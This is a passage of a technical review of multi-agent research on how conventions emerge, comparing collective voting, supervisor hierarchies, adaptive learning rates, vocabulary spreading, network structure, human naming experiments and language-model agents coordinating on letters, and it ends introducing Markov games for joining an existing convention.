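
Take a driver with five neighbours who has so far played left twice and right twice with all of them. A match pays 1 and a mismatch −1. In the coming step, A, B and C will drive on the left and D and E on the right:

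| Neighbour | Links | Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Recommendation | Left after this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.19 | −0.19 | left | 0.27 |
| B | 3 | −0.01 | −0.19 | left | 0.09 |
| C | 2 | 0.01 | −0.01 | left | 0.11 |
| D | 9 | −0.19 | 0.19 | right | −0.27 |
| E | 4 | −0.19 | 0.19 | right | −0.27 |

Left wins the majority vote three to two, so the driver plays left with everyone and updates only its estimates for left. With structure-based weights, right would win by 13 to 7, because D is a hub. Right would also win if the driver averaged its estimates instead of counting votes, with an average of −0.002 against −0.038 for left. The vote gives a different result because B and C each count as a full vote, even though the evidence from them is weak.

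The agents also have to explore. In *global exploration*, an agent replaces the result of the vote with a random action in 10 percent of steps. In *local exploration*, it randomises each recommendation with that probability before the vote. With two actions, half of the random choices change nothing, so each recommendation flips with a probability of 5 percent. If the five recommendations are split three to two, these flips change the outcome of the vote about 13 percent of the time. If all five agree, the flips change it only about once in 900 steps. Local exploration therefore changes the outcome less often as a neighbourhood comes to agree, although the algorithm never lowers the exploration rate.

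### Seven steps instead of thirty-three

The main experiment used 100 agents with 12 neighbours each on average, on a small-world network with a rewiring probability of 80 percent. Yu and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times. All runs reached 90 percent agreement, about half of them on each side of the road:

| Method | Steps to 90 percent | Final average reward | Encounters per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
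| Pairwise learning | 33 | 0.80 | about 33 |
| Collective, global exploration | 10 | 0.80 | about 120 |
| Collective, local exploration | 7 | 0.99 | about 84 |

The last column multiplies the number of steps by the number of neighbours an agent learns from in each.

The difference in final reward comes from exploration. When agents choose at random 10 percent of the time, they earn only about 0.81 even if they all agree on a convention, which is roughly what they earned under pairwise learning and under global exploration. Under local exploration, the vote removes nearly all the random choices. A pairwise learner could get the same benefit by exploring less once its encounters go well.

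Exploration also affects the measured speed, because Yu and colleagues counted the actions agents played rather than the ones they preferred. When 90 percent of agents prefer the right but explore in this way, only 86 percent drive on the right in a given step. Under pairwise learning or global exploration, about 94 percent had to prefer the same side before 90 percent drove on it. This may explain part of the gap between 7 and 10 steps.

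In other tests, agreement took longer as the population grew from 50 to 1,000 agents. The three learning algorithms ranked in the same order of speed as in Sen's experiments. Yu and colleagues say fictitious play was slow because agents need time to estimate how often their neighbours choose each action. The WoLF-PHC figures may be unreliable because the published settings have agents learn four times faster when winning than when losing, the reverse of what the algorithm prescribes.

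### More encounters or better use of them?

Collective learning was nearly five times as fast as pairwise learning when measured in steps, but it needed about two and a half times as many encounters (84 against 33). Pairwise agents would still have needed fewer if they also learned whenever a neighbour picked them, which would double their encounters to 66. The main experiment therefore shows that agents agree in fewer steps when each step contains many more encounters, but it gives no evidence that voting uses encounters more efficiently.

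Yu and colleagues did not run a control that could separate the effect of extra encounters from the effect of keeping separate estimates for each neighbour and counting votes. One such control would be an agent that plays a single action with all 12 neighbours but uses the rewards to update one shared set of estimates. If collective learning still outperformed this agent, the advantage would come from the separate estimates and the vote. Giving pairwise learners 12 encounters per step would test the effect of the extra encounters.

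The experiment on neighbourhood size has the same problem. Agents agreed sooner as the average number of neighbours rose from 4 to 20, and Yu and colleagues attribute this to clustering. But rewiring 80 percent of the links destroys most of a small-world network's clustering, and each additional neighbour also adds an encounter per step.

Voting has a clearer advantage when rewards are unreliable. In another test, each agent had a 20 percent chance of receiving a distorted reward, off by as much as 5 points in either direction. Collective learners still agreed quickly, while pairwise learners were slow and reached only a low level of agreement. Having 12 rewards per step helps here too, but voting also limits the effect of each distorted reward. A reward of −4 for a successful encounter can reverse the recommendation for one neighbour, but that changes only one vote out of 12. A pairwise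 learner has a single set of estimates, in which the same error would outweigh several normal rewards.

Whether the number of steps or the number of encounters matters more depends on the application. Programs on a computer network may be able to exchange messages with all their neighbours at once, in which case 7 steps are faster than 33. Drivers meet other cars one at a time, so the number of encounters matters more for them. Collective learners also have to recognise their neighbours and store estimates for each. A driver with 12 neighbours would store 24 numbers, while one of Sen's Q-learners stores two.

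### Where a majority vote fails

A vote among neighbours keeps the hub in Villatoro's claw on the left, because its three leaves drive on the left and only its one outside neighbour drives on the right. Structure-based weights, which count each neighbour's vote by its number of links, could switch the hub to the right. Each leaf has one link and the outside neighbour has five, so right would win by five to three, and the leaves would then switch too.

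Yu and colleagues tested the weights on all three kinds of network. Their scale-free network gained one link with each new agent, which makes it tree-like, like Villatoro's. On that network, structure-based weights did no better than the other two kinds, although all three outperformed pairwise learning. The published curves show average rewards over 500 steps, so they don't show how many runs ended in full agreement. On the grid and the small-world network, performance-based voting was very slow at first, probably because it gives more weight to neighbours who already agree with the agent, which reinforces local differences.

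Hao, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Heuristic collective learning for efficient and robust emergence of social norms*, a paper Yu co-wrote, report that collective learning succeeds only in games where everyone must choose the same action. It fails in games where one player must go and the other yield, as at a crossing, though pairwise learning can solve these. The likely reason is that the 2013 agents play one action with all their neighbours. If three drivers are all linked to each other, at least two must play the same action and so fail to coordinate. Hao and colleagues gave each agent separate estimates for its two roles, as Sen had done, and had it hold a separate vote for each role.

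They also changed the estimates to deal with games in which the best conventions are risky. In one of these games, two players who both choose *a* or both choose *c* get 10 each, and two who choose *b* get 7. If *a* meets *c*, each loses 30. All other combinations pay nothing. Against partners who choose at random, *a* earns (10 + 0 − 30)/3 = −6.7 on average and *b* earns 2.3, so ordinary learners retreat to *b*. Hao and colleagues therefore added a bonus to each estimate:

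*EV(a)* = *Q(a)* + *c* × *f(a)* × *R*ₘₐₓ*(a)*

*R*ₘₐₓ is the highest reward received so far, *f* is how often the action has produced it, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. With random partners, the bonus is 3.3*c* for action *a* and 2.3*c* for *b*, so *a* scores higher than *b* if *c* is above 9. As more partners choose *a*, a smaller *c* is enough. Agents with this bonus reached a good convention in all four types of game that Hao and colleagues tried, while both older methods failed in the risky ones.

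### Supervisors

Agents who vote still see only their own neighbourhood. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2015), in *Hierarchical Learning for Emergence of Social Norms in Networked Multiagent Systems*, added a layer of *supervisors*, each responsible for a cluster of agents. The agents went back to one encounter per step, so extra encounters can't explain any improvement. After each encounter:

1. Every agent reports its action and reward to its supervisor.
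2. The supervisor finds the most common action in its cluster and the average reward it earned.
3. It compares notes with a neighbouring supervisor and may adopt that supervisor's action instead.
4. It tells its agents the result, and they adjust how they learn.

The agents don't have to obey. An agent whose action matches the supervisor's lowers its learning rate, and one whose action differs raises it:

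- match: α ← (1 − λ)α
- mismatch: α ← (1 − λ)α + λ

With λ = 0.1, ten matches in a row lower a learning rate α of 0.1 to 0.03, and ten mismatches raise it to 0.69. An agent that keeps mismatching therefore reacts strongly to its next few encounters, while one that keeps matching hardly reacts. The exploration rate can follow a similar rule. *The Price of Governance*, a 2018 paper that uses the same design, prints the mismatch rule with α and λ exchanged in the first term. That version would lower any learning rate above about 0.18 instead of raising it.

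The exchange between supervisors uses a formula from evolutionary game theory. Supervisor *x* adopts the action of supervisor *y* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*u*ᵧ − *u*ₓ)))

where *u* is the average reward of each one's action. Successful actions are supposed to spread in this way. But rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the difference is at most 2, and with the published value of β = 0.1 the probability stays between 0.45 and 0.55. Supervisors copy each other almost by coin toss. Most of the benefit must come from pooling information within clusters and from the changing learning and exploration rates.

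Yu and colleagues tested the design on a ten-by-ten grid with four options and four-by-four clusters. Supervised agents reached a higher level of agreement than pairwise learners. *The Price of Governance* (2018) repeats the comparison over 1,000 runs and adds learners whose learning or exploration rate falls without supervision. The supervised agents still reached a higher level of agreement, so their advantage doesn't come only from exploring less over time.

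That paper also compares cluster sizes. Larger clusters improve agreement but put agents farther from their supervisor, which the paper treats as a communication cost. It looks for the size that minimises √(*A*² + *M*²), where *A* is the share of agents outside the main convention and *M* is the communication cost relative to having a single supervisor for everyone. On a 30 by 30 grid, the best clusters measured seven by seven, but only under this formula, which is arbitrary and gives both terms equal weight. The published curve implies that clusters of that size leave 13 to 19 percent of agents outside the main convention, depending on which of the two quantities is on the horizontal axis.

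Supervision requires more information than any method discussed so far, because a supervisor must see the action and reward of every agent in its cluster. Yang, Hao, Sen and colleagues (2018) note in *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* that the 2015 version, like collective learning, works only when everyone must choose the same action. In their version, agents also report which role they played, and supervisors send back rules and suggestions that can cover cases where agents must act differently, such as when one yields to another at a crossing.

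### Learning rates without supervisors

In *An Adaptive Learning Framework for Efficient Emergence of Social Norms* (2016), Yu, Lv, Sen and colleagues kept the changing rates but removed the supervisors. Each agent remembers its last few actions and rewards and works out which action has served it best. It compares this action with one neighbour's best action, using the same copying formula, and treats the result as a guide. It then raises or lowers its learning rate, its exploration rate or both, depending on whether it has just followed the guide. This requires little extra information beyond a short memory, one neighbour's best action and the average reward that action earned.

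Yu, Tan and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling Adaptive Learning Behaviours for Consensus Formation in Human Societies*, measured the effect with 100 agents, four options and 10,000 runs per setting. The table shows how many runs ended in *full* agreement and, in brackets, the average number of steps:

| Network | Fixed rates | Adaptive learning rate | Adaptive exploration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
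| Grid | 46.6% (4,288) | 66.1% (4,113) | 74.7% (1,180) | 86.7% (1,029) |
| Small-world | 46.5% (4,450) | 71.6% (4,077) | 91.6% (1,735) | 98.4% (862) |
| Scale-free | 90.4% (3,204) | 93.1% (3,075) | 100% (246) | 100% (162) |

The averages appear to leave out failed runs. If runs lasted 10,000 steps and failures counted as 10,000, the average for fixed rates on the grid would be above 5,000.

Adapting the exploration rate saved far more time than adapting the learning rate. An agent on the edge of a subconvention often fails, so it explores more and is more likely to discover that the other option works with some of its neighbours. The learners with fixed rates explored in only 1 percent of encounters, a tenth of the rate in the 2013 study. Yu and colleagues don't report results for a higher fixed rate, so part of the gain may come from this low baseline.

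When each new agent added one link, making the scale-free network a tree, only 3 percent of runs with adaptive exploration reached full agreement, after about 6,000 steps on average. When each new agent added two links, as in the table's scale-free networks, all runs with adaptive exploration reached full agreement, in 228 steps.

### When there are many options

In 2013, Yu and colleagues found that collective learning slowed down steadily as they raised the number of options from 2 to 20. With two options, an agent can tell from a failed encounter what would have worked, but with 20, a failure rules out only one option. Two agents who choose at random among *n* options match with probability 1/*n*, so their average reward is 2/*n* − 1, which is 0 for two options but −0.9 for 20. With 20 options, almost every early encounter therefore fails, whatever the agent tries. Different options can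 also take hold in different parts of the network.

In the 2016 experiments, which went up to 200 options, agents that adapted both rates still reached higher agreement, and sooner, than agents with fixed rates. With 100 or 200 options, though, agreement was still rising after 10,000 steps. Too much exploration could also prevent a convention from forming. When agents with 50 or 100 options could raise their exploration rate to 0.8 or more, they got stuck in a loop in which random choices caused failures and failures caused more random choices. A cap of 0.6 or lower avoided this, but with only 4 or 10 options, a higher cap led to faster agreement.

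### Ten billion vocabularies

Even 200 options are few compared with the number a language allows. In *Robust coordination in large convention spaces*, Salazar, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Arcos (2010) had 1,000 agents try to agree on a vocabulary that assigns one of ten words to each of ten concepts. Of the ten billion possible vocabularies, only about one in 2,800 is unambiguous, meaning that it has a different word for every concept. The agents must find an unambiguous vocabulary as well as agree on it, and possibly none of them has one at the start.

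Their method relies on *spreading*, in which agents pass conventions on to their neighbours:

1. From time to time, an agent sends its neighbours part of its vocabulary, with a score for how well it has been understood.
2. A neighbour takes the offer with the highest score, but only if that score beats its own, and inserts the new part into its vocabulary.
3. Very rarely, an agent changes a word at random.
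4. An agent whose success is unstable can stop accepting offers for a while, which protects it against corrupted messages.

Salazar and colleagues added these features one at a time and measured the quality of the most common vocabulary, meaning the percentage of its words that stand for a single concept:

| What agents do | Small-world | Scale-free |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a random neighbour's whole vocabulary | 70% | 63% |
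| Copy the whole vocabulary with the best score | 86.5% | 80% |
| Copy part of the vocabulary with the best score | at least 90% | at least 90% |
| Also change words at random | 100% | 100% |

Copying parts of vocabularies lets agents combine the best of two mediocre ones. With random changes as well, the population found a perfect vocabulary after about 13,000 time steps on small-world networks and 45,000 on scale-free ones. Agents on the scale-free network agreed sooner, but on a worse vocabulary that was then hard to replace, much as in Pujol and Delgado's experiments with unequal payoffs. More frequent random changes sped up the search but reduced agreement. With ten times as many, the scale-free population found a perfect vocabulary in about 15,000 steps, but only 81 percent of agents shared it, compared with 99 percent at the lower rate.

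Wang, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Convention Emergence through Decoupled Reinforcement Social Learning with Teacher-Student Mechanism*, returned to reinforcement learning. Their agents learn a word for each concept separately, so they face ten games with ten options each instead of one game with ten billion options. Agents choose only among words they haven't already used for another concept, which rules out most ambiguity from the start. In the variant called *multiple-R*, an agent averages its own rewards for a word with its neighbours' rewards, giving more weight to neighbours with more links, and learns from that average. Less experienced agents can also ask others for advice on which word to use.

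With 1,000 agents, multiple-R with advice brought 90 percent of the population to one perfect vocabulary in 12,534 episodes on small-world networks and 16,162 on scale-free ones. Wang and colleagues also ran Salazar's method, which failed to reach 80 percent agreement on any network within 60,000 steps. This contradicts Salazar's own results. The agents in the 2018 study had about 20 neighbours instead of 10 and received randomly varying rewards, which could make the scores that guide spreading less reliable. Salazar had also found that the outcome was sensitive to the spreading and random-change rates, and Wang and colleagues don't list the rates they used.

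Salazar's 13,000 steps on small-world networks and Wang's 12,534 episodes are not directly comparable. An episode contains several rounds of communication for each agent, while in a step of Salazar's simulation each agent starts only one. Wang's method may therefore need more encounters even though the two figures are close, so the two papers don't show which method is more efficient.

Agreement on a whole vocabulary is also a strict standard. Two perfect vocabularies that differ in only two concepts count as different conventions, even though their users understand each other 80 percent of the time if all concepts come up equally often. Wang and colleagues found that communication often succeeded well before any single vocabulary dominated.

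They did not test Yu's methods because, they said, these were designed for small problems. They describe earlier work of this kind as handling up to 6 conventions, although Yu had gone up to 200. A more important difference than the number of options is that Yu's options have no parts, so an agent can't combine halves of two options, learn one piece at a time, or learn anything about the other options from success with one. Both Salazar's and Wang's methods rely on a vocabulary being made up of separate words.

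## Why the network findings disagree

Salazar's time steps and Wang's episodes are different units, so it is hard to compare how fast their agents agreed. The same is true of the network experiments of Delgado, Sen and Villatoro, whose results also conflict. On scale-free networks, Delgado's agents agreed about as fast as on complete ones, but Villatoro's got stuck, with small groups holding out. Delgado's agents were extremely slow to agree on a ring, where they met only close neighbours, while Sen's drivers on a grid agreed soonest when they met only the four drivers next to them.

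The experiments differ in at least five respects:

| | Delgado | Sen's grid | Villatoro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One time step | one pair plays | every driver picks a partner | every agent picks a partner |
| Agents | 100 to 50,000 | 225 | mostly 100 |
| Main learning rule | HCR | WoLF-PHC, Q-learning | Q-learning |
| Links per agent | about 12 (scale-free), 12 or 24 (ring) | 4 to 224 | about 2 (scale-free) |
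| Test of success | 90 percent use the same action | average payoff of 3.5 | everyone agrees |

Differences in the number of links and the test of success together explain why the findings on scale-free networks conflict. The conflict over local links is harder to resolve, because Sen's experiments varied both how many partners a driver had and how far away they were.

### Clock, population size and learning rule

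Delgado counts one time step each time a single pair plays. On Sen's grid and in Villatoro's simulations, every agent starts an encounter in each step, so one step with 225 drivers contains 225 encounters. Dividing Delgado's times by the number of agents, *N*, puts them on the same scale. The ring's time then grows as *N*² instead of *N*³, and the faster networks' times grow as log *N* instead of *N* log *N*. For a given population size, the division shrinks all the times by the same factor, so it can't change which network is fastest.

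Lack of time doesn't explain Villatoro's result either. The limit of a million steps allowed 100 agents 100 million encounters. If agreement on a scale-free network takes a constant times *N* log *N* encounters, as Delgado's results suggest, that constant would have to be above 200,000 for 100 agents to need so many.

Delgado also warned that updating all agents at the same instant can itself produce patterns, so Delgado's simulations let only one pair act at a time. Mukherjee and colleagues' grid experiments largely avoid this problem too, because the program goes through the drivers one by one and each learns from the encounter it started.

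Population size doesn't explain the deadlocks on scale-free networks. Griffiths and Anand (2012), in *The Impact of Social Placement of Non-Learning Agents on Convention Emergence*, gave 500 agents Villatoro's history-based reward and counted a population as converged once 90 percent of the learners preferred the same action. Populations on scale-free networks converged in less than about 700 steps on average, and the trends were similar with 100 and 1,000 agents. Small-world networks took about four times as long, and they were also slower than scale-free networks in Delgado's experiments.

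The learning rule doesn't explain the deadlocks either, since Villatoro's agents got stuck with Delgado's switching rule as well as with Q-learning. Nor does it explain why agreement was slow on Delgado's ring. In an early experiment by Villatoro and colleagues, the time Q-learners needed to agree rose much faster with population size on a ring with eight neighbours each than on a scale-free network. Larger neighbourhoods sped up agreement on the ring until each agent could meet half the population, but they slowed it among Sen's Q-learners on the grid.

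The models also differ in who learns from an encounter. Both players learn in Delgado's model, but on the grid only the driver who picked the partner learns. When Villatoro and colleagues tried both versions on the ring, agents reached a convention faster with larger neighbourhoods in each.

The make-up of the population can hide a network's effect without reversing it. When Griffiths and Anand added 50 agents that never changed their action, the difference between small-world and scale-free networks became insignificant. Neighbourhood size also stopped mattering on Sen's grid when the drivers used three different learning algorithms.

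### One link per newcomer or two

Villatoro's scale-free networks were trees. Each new agent joined with one link, and about two-thirds of the agents had only one neighbour. Delgado's networks averaged 12 links per agent. New agents there joined with two links, so probably few of them had only one neighbour, although later rewiring could remove a link.

Yu's 2016 experiments show how much density matters, because they applied the same strict test, full agreement, to both kinds of network. With adaptive exploration, only 3 percent of runs reached full agreement when each newcomer added one link, but all of them did when each newcomer added two. Yu's agents had four options and adjusted their exploration rates, so these percentages may not apply to Delgado's agents, but no other experiment isolates the effect of density as clearly.

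A second link matters because it gives a small group a way out. Take the hub with three leaves that drives on the left and has one outside neighbour on the right. Suppose each leaf also has a link to someone in the right-hand majority. The group can now dissolve in four steps:

1. A leaf has one neighbour on each side, so left and right pay the same and chance can move it to the right.
2. The hub then has two neighbours on each side.
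3. A second leaf drifts to the right, and the hub has three neighbours on the right and one on the left. It gains by switching.
4. The last leaf now has only right-hand neighbours and follows.

No agent has to accept a lower average payoff. On a tree, however, the leaves have no outside neighbours, so the hub would have to move first and accept a lower payoff.

Whether a run with a small group of hold-outs counts as a success depends on the test used. If four of 100 agents keep a different convention from the rest, agreement is 96 percent, which passes Delgado's 90 percent test but fails Villatoro's. With two such groups, agreement would be 92 percent, which still passes Delgado's test.

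Villatoro's own papers used different tests for agreement. The early paper required 90 percent agreement, and 100 agents on a scale-free network reached it within about 22,000 steps on average, even with memories of up to 200 plays. The later paper required full agreement, and the population never reached it when both players learned. The two papers also used different reward rules and memory lengths, so this is not a controlled comparison. Griffiths and Anand used the later paper's reward rule with a 90 percent test, and their populations on scale-free networks reached it. But they also changed the network density, to about six links per agent.

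Together, the experiments cover all four combinations:

| Scale-free network | 90 percent agreement | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, one link per newcomer | quick (Villatoro) | rare (Villatoro, Yu) |
| Two or more links per newcomer | quick (Delgado, Griffiths and Anand) | in 90 to 100 percent of runs (Yu) |

Delgado's results don't contradict Villatoro's, because Delgado used the denser networks and the looser test, while Villatoro used trees and the strict test. Villatoro, Sabater-Mir and Sen (2011) describe the subconventions as metastable, meaning they last a long time but can eventually dissolve. This is consistent with Shoham and Tennenholtz's proof that agreement is certain in the long run.

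### What an average payoff can hide

Sen's team measured success by payoff, where a match earned 4 and a mismatch earned −1. If drivers meet at random and a share *p* of them drive on the right, two drivers match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². At 90 percent agreement that is 0.82, and the average payoff is 4 × 0.82 − 0.18 = 3.1. An average of 3.5 requires matches in nine of ten encounters, which takes about 95 percent agreement. The payoff test is therefore stricter than Delgado's for a well-mixed population.

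On a grid with local links, it can be much looser. The figures that follow are calculated here from the published payoffs and grid size, and don't appear in the papers on the grid.

Picture the 15 by 15 grid split into two bands, with eight rows of drivers on the left and seven on the right. Opposite edges of the grid are joined, so the bands meet along two boundaries, each crossed by 15 links. With four neighbours per driver there are 450 links in all, and only 30 of them join drivers who disagree. The average payoff is

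(420 × 4 − 30 × 1) / 450 = 3.67

This passes the test, although only 53 percent of the drivers are on the same side. The result depends entirely on whom the drivers can meet:

| Neighbours per driver | Encounters that match | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 3.67 |
| 60 | 76% | 2.78 |
| 224 (everyone) | 50% | 1.50 |

The same split thus looks like success in the smallest neighbourhoods and like coin-tossing in the largest.

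A straight boundary is also stable. A driver next to it has three neighbours on its own side and one on the other, so it earns 2.75 by keeping its convention and would earn 0.25 by switching. On a ring, an agent at the edge of a bloc has as many neighbours in the other bloc as in its own, so it can drift either way.

Random exploration lowers these payoffs. If drivers choose at random in 4 percent of encounters, the two bands earn 3.497, just short of the threshold. At 10 percent they earn 3.26, while full agreement earns 3.53. Mukherjee and colleagues set their Q-learners' exploration at 10 percent, so a divided grid of Q-learners would fall well below the threshold. They give no exploration rate for WoLF-PHC, which they used in most of the grid experiments. If the rate were below about 4 percent, a divided grid would meet the threshold.

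There is no sign that this happened. In the published snapshots, the whole grid settles on one side of the road. In the runs with two opposed fixed drivers, all the learners ended up on the same side every time. But the payoff curves show average payoffs throughout a run, and those rise as soon as neighbours agree, even if distant drivers do not. The curves may therefore exaggerate the early lead of small neighbourhoods.

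Local success without a convention does occur in other models. When Toshiharu Sugawara had agents learn to resolve conflicts in a Markov game on several kinds of network, they sometimes learned locally consistent actions but no convention.

### Four neighbours against sixty

The payoff test can't explain the whole advantage of small neighbourhoods, because the Q-learners also benefited from them and could not have passed the test while the grid was divided.

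Sen's results conflict with Delgado's partly because the two experiments varied different things. Delgado compared local links with long-range ones, and gave agents a similar number of links on most of the networks. On Sen's grid, a larger neighbourhood gave each driver more partners as well as more distant ones. A driver with four neighbours learns from each of them once every four iterations on average, while a driver who can meet anyone learns from a given partner once every 224. In 100 iterations, about as long as the Q-learners needed, the second driver would pick only about a third of the others.

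Having few partners also makes it easier to choose a side at the start. If everyone begins with a coin toss, one side leads the other by an average of 37.5 percentage points among four neighbours, which makes the more popular side worth about 1.9 more per encounter. Among 224 partners the average lead is only about 5 points, worth less than 0.3. A driver with few neighbours therefore gets a clearer signal at once, although it may favour different sides in different parts of the grid.

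Those local differences then have to disappear, which can happen fairly quickly on this grid. With four neighbours per driver, the 225-driver grid has a diameter of 14, while a ring with the same number of drivers and neighbours would have a diameter of 56. Baronchelli's naming model suggests that the time to agreement grows with the number of agents times the square of the diameter. If the constants are similar, the ring would take 16 times as long as the grid.

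The advantage of small neighbourhoods would probably shrink or reverse in a larger population. The number of encounters each agent needs grows in proportion to *N* on a grid in Baronchelli's model, but only as log *N* in a well-mixed population, according to Delgado's measurements. Going from 225 to 22,500 drivers would then multiply the encounters each driver needs by 100 on a grid, but by less than 2 in a well-mixed population. Mukherjee and colleagues used only one grid size, so they could not have seen such a reversal, though they planned to study the trade-off between frequent encounters and local differences more closely.

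A cleaner experiment would give every driver four neighbours and vary only where the links lead. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) ran a similar experiment with people.

### People on three networks

In each round of the face-naming experiment that Hawkins and colleagues describe, the program paired two neighbours in a network. The pair lost money if their names for the face didn't match, and they saw each other's choice afterwards. The face stayed the same for the whole game. Participants didn't know how many people were taking part or how many neighbours they had, and nobody earned anything for agreement across the group.

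The first groups had 24 people. On a ring lattice, each person had four nearby neighbours. On a random network, each also had four neighbours, but anywhere in the group. In the mixed groups, anyone could meet anyone. The outcomes after about 25 rounds were:

| | Ring lattice | Random network | Full mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters that succeeded | at most 75% | at most 75% | 100% |
| People using the most popular name | 33% on average | 33% on average | everyone, by rounds 20 to 22 |

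In some ring groups, half of the encounters succeeded as early as round 4. The mixed groups did worse at first because people rarely met the same partner again, but their early failures kept local names from becoming established. By round 12, more than 60 percent of a mixed group used the same name, while no name ever passed 45 percent on the ring.

The experiment shows that people can often coordinate with their neighbours while the group as a whole is far from agreement. If three names had equal shares and people met at random, only a third of encounters would succeed. On the ring, up to three-quarters succeeded, because people using the same name were mostly neighbours. The ring would have ranked first on early payoffs but far behind the mixed groups on agreement.

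The result for random networks is less expected, because random links made agreement much faster than local ones in Delgado's simulations but made no visible difference here. The small size of the groups may be the reason. On a ring of 24 people with four neighbours each, no two people are more than six links apart, so random links can't shorten the distances by much. The games were also short, so the groups on both networks might have agreed eventually. Centola and Baronchelli limit their conclusion to the timescale they observed.

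They repeated the experiment with 48 people and got the same pattern. On the ring and the random network, a few local names replaced the rest, but none reached a majority. Every mixed group agreed on a single name.

The findings also seem to clash with Sen's grid, where local links helped. The number of options could explain the difference. Two neighbouring groups of drivers who independently settle on a side of the road choose the same side half the time. But groups inventing a name for a face almost never choose the same name, so most early local agreements lead to conflicts later. This is a conjecture, because neither experiment varied the number of options and the network together.

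### Language-model agents with short and long memories

Groups of language-model agents can play the same kind of game. According to *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed in 2025 that these groups can develop shared conventions when any agent can meet any other. In the 2026 paper, Aliakbar Mehdizadeh and Martin Hilbert placed the agents on networks and varied how much they remembered.

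Each of their populations had 16 agents, all run by Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. In every round, the program picked one link at random, and the two agents on that link each chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, each agent gained 100 points. If not, each lost 50 points. An agent's prompt listed its last 2, 5 or 10 encounters, with both agents' choices and whether they had matched. Each run lasted 1,600 rounds, or about 200 encounters per agent. The experiment covered eight networks and three memory lengths, with 18 runs of each combination, for a total of 432. The letters were close to neutral, since the model chose all ten about equally often in 2,000 prompts without any history.

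Every agent had exactly three neighbours. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call four of the networks decentralised, because their links are spread out and the distances between agents are short. The other four, which they call centralised, consist largely of tight clusters joined by a few bridges. That name could mislead, because these networks have no hubs and are more like Delgado's ring than a scale-free network.

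Memory had opposite effects on the two groups of networks:

| | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds to settle, memory of 2 | 419 | 926 |
| Rounds to settle, memory of 10 | 615 | 190 |
| Final success rate, memory of 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| Final success rate, memory of 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

A run counts as settled when the number of letters in use stays close to that run's final level. It can therefore settle with several letters still in use, as usually happened on the centralised networks. With a memory of ten, these networks settled about three times as fast as the decentralised ones but kept more rival conventions. Longer memory increased the number of surviving conventions on both kinds of network. The count includes every letter agents play, so occasional stray choices may inflate it.

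Which networks do better again depends on the measure, and also on the memory size. With a memory of ten, the centralised networks settle faster and have more successful encounters, but the decentralised ones come closer to a single convention. With a memory of two, the decentralised networks do better on all three measures.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert explain the reversal by what agents remember. In a tight cluster, an agent keeps meeting the same few partners, so a long memory fills up with the same letter and the cluster quickly settles on it. A short memory holds too little to keep a local convention stable when some partners use another letter. On a decentralised network, a long memory mostly preserves choices that other agents have since given up, as it did for Shoham and Tennenholtz's agents.

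An agent's position within its network also mattered. Agents on bridges between clusters had lower success rates than others in the same network, and the gap was larger with memories of five or ten than with a memory of two. Agents whose neighbours were linked to each other did better, especially with long memories. Villatoro's hub was in a similar position to the bridge agents, since it was the only member of its group that ever failed to coordinate.

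### Which learning rule the language models resemble

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. *Fictitious play* predicts that an agent picks the letter its recent partners have used most. The reward-based rule predicts that it picks the letter that has earned it the most per play. Take an agent that remembers three encounters:

| Own choice | Partner's choice | Points |
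|---|---|---|
| M | Y | −50 |
| P | P | 100 |
| P | J | −50 |

Under fictitious play, Y, P and J are equally good. One partner in three used each of them, so each has an expected payoff of 100/3 − 50 × 2/3 = 0. Under the reward-based rule, P is best, with an average payoff of 25. M has an average of −50, and letters the agent has never tried count as 0.

Both rules predicted the choices far better than chance, even while many letters were still in use. Fictitious play fit better at every memory length, especially with a memory of two. It did better both on accuracy and on a stricter measure based on how much probability each rule gives to the letter the agent chose. Accuracy alone would be weak evidence for fictitious play, because it counts a prediction as correct if the agent picks any of the tied letters, and fictitious play often produces ties.

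The instructions may have encouraged this behaviour. The model had to use its history to decide which letter was most likely to succeed in the next round, which amounts to predicting its partner's choice. A prompt that showed only the agent's own choices and points would test whether the models also learn this way without seeing what their partners chose.

In Sen's experiments, fictitious players took about 50,000 iterations to agree, far longer than any other learner. The language-model agents settled within 1,000 rounds under all the conditions above, although often without full agreement. Their short memories probably help them settle faster, because they drop observations older than ten encounters. With two options, Delgado's switching rule also amounts to following the majority of one's recent partners, so these agents may be closer to Delgado's than to Sen's fictitious players.

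To check whether the results depend on one model, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the recorded histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2 percent. The check covers only single decisions. A population of agents using another model could still settle differently over a whole run, since a difference of 5 percent per decision can add up over hundreds of encounters.

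## Lerer and Peysakhovich: joining a group that already has a convention

All the populations described so far start without a convention, but a self-driving car joins traffic that already has one. It has to learn what other drivers do, preferably before it drives among them. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, asked how an agent that trains in a simulator can learn the convention of a group it has hardly seen. They added a few observations of the group to the training, and 20 were enough in their traffic game.

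### Markov games and incompatible conventions

Their agents play over many steps, so they need policies for whole situations instead of single choices. A *partially observed Markov game* consists of:

- players 1 to *N*
- a set of states, such as the possible positions of all the cars
- a set of actions for each player
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and combination of actions
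- a reward function *R*ᵢ for each player, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions
- an observation function *O*ᵢ for each player, which determines what that player can see of the state.

A policy πᵢ gives player *i* an action for each observation, and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone else. The value *V*ᵢ(*s*, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) is player *i*'s expected total discounted reward from state *s* onwards. A policy is a *best response* to π₋ᵢ if no other policy has a higher value from any state. In an equilibrium, and so in a convention, every player's policy is a best response to the others' policies.

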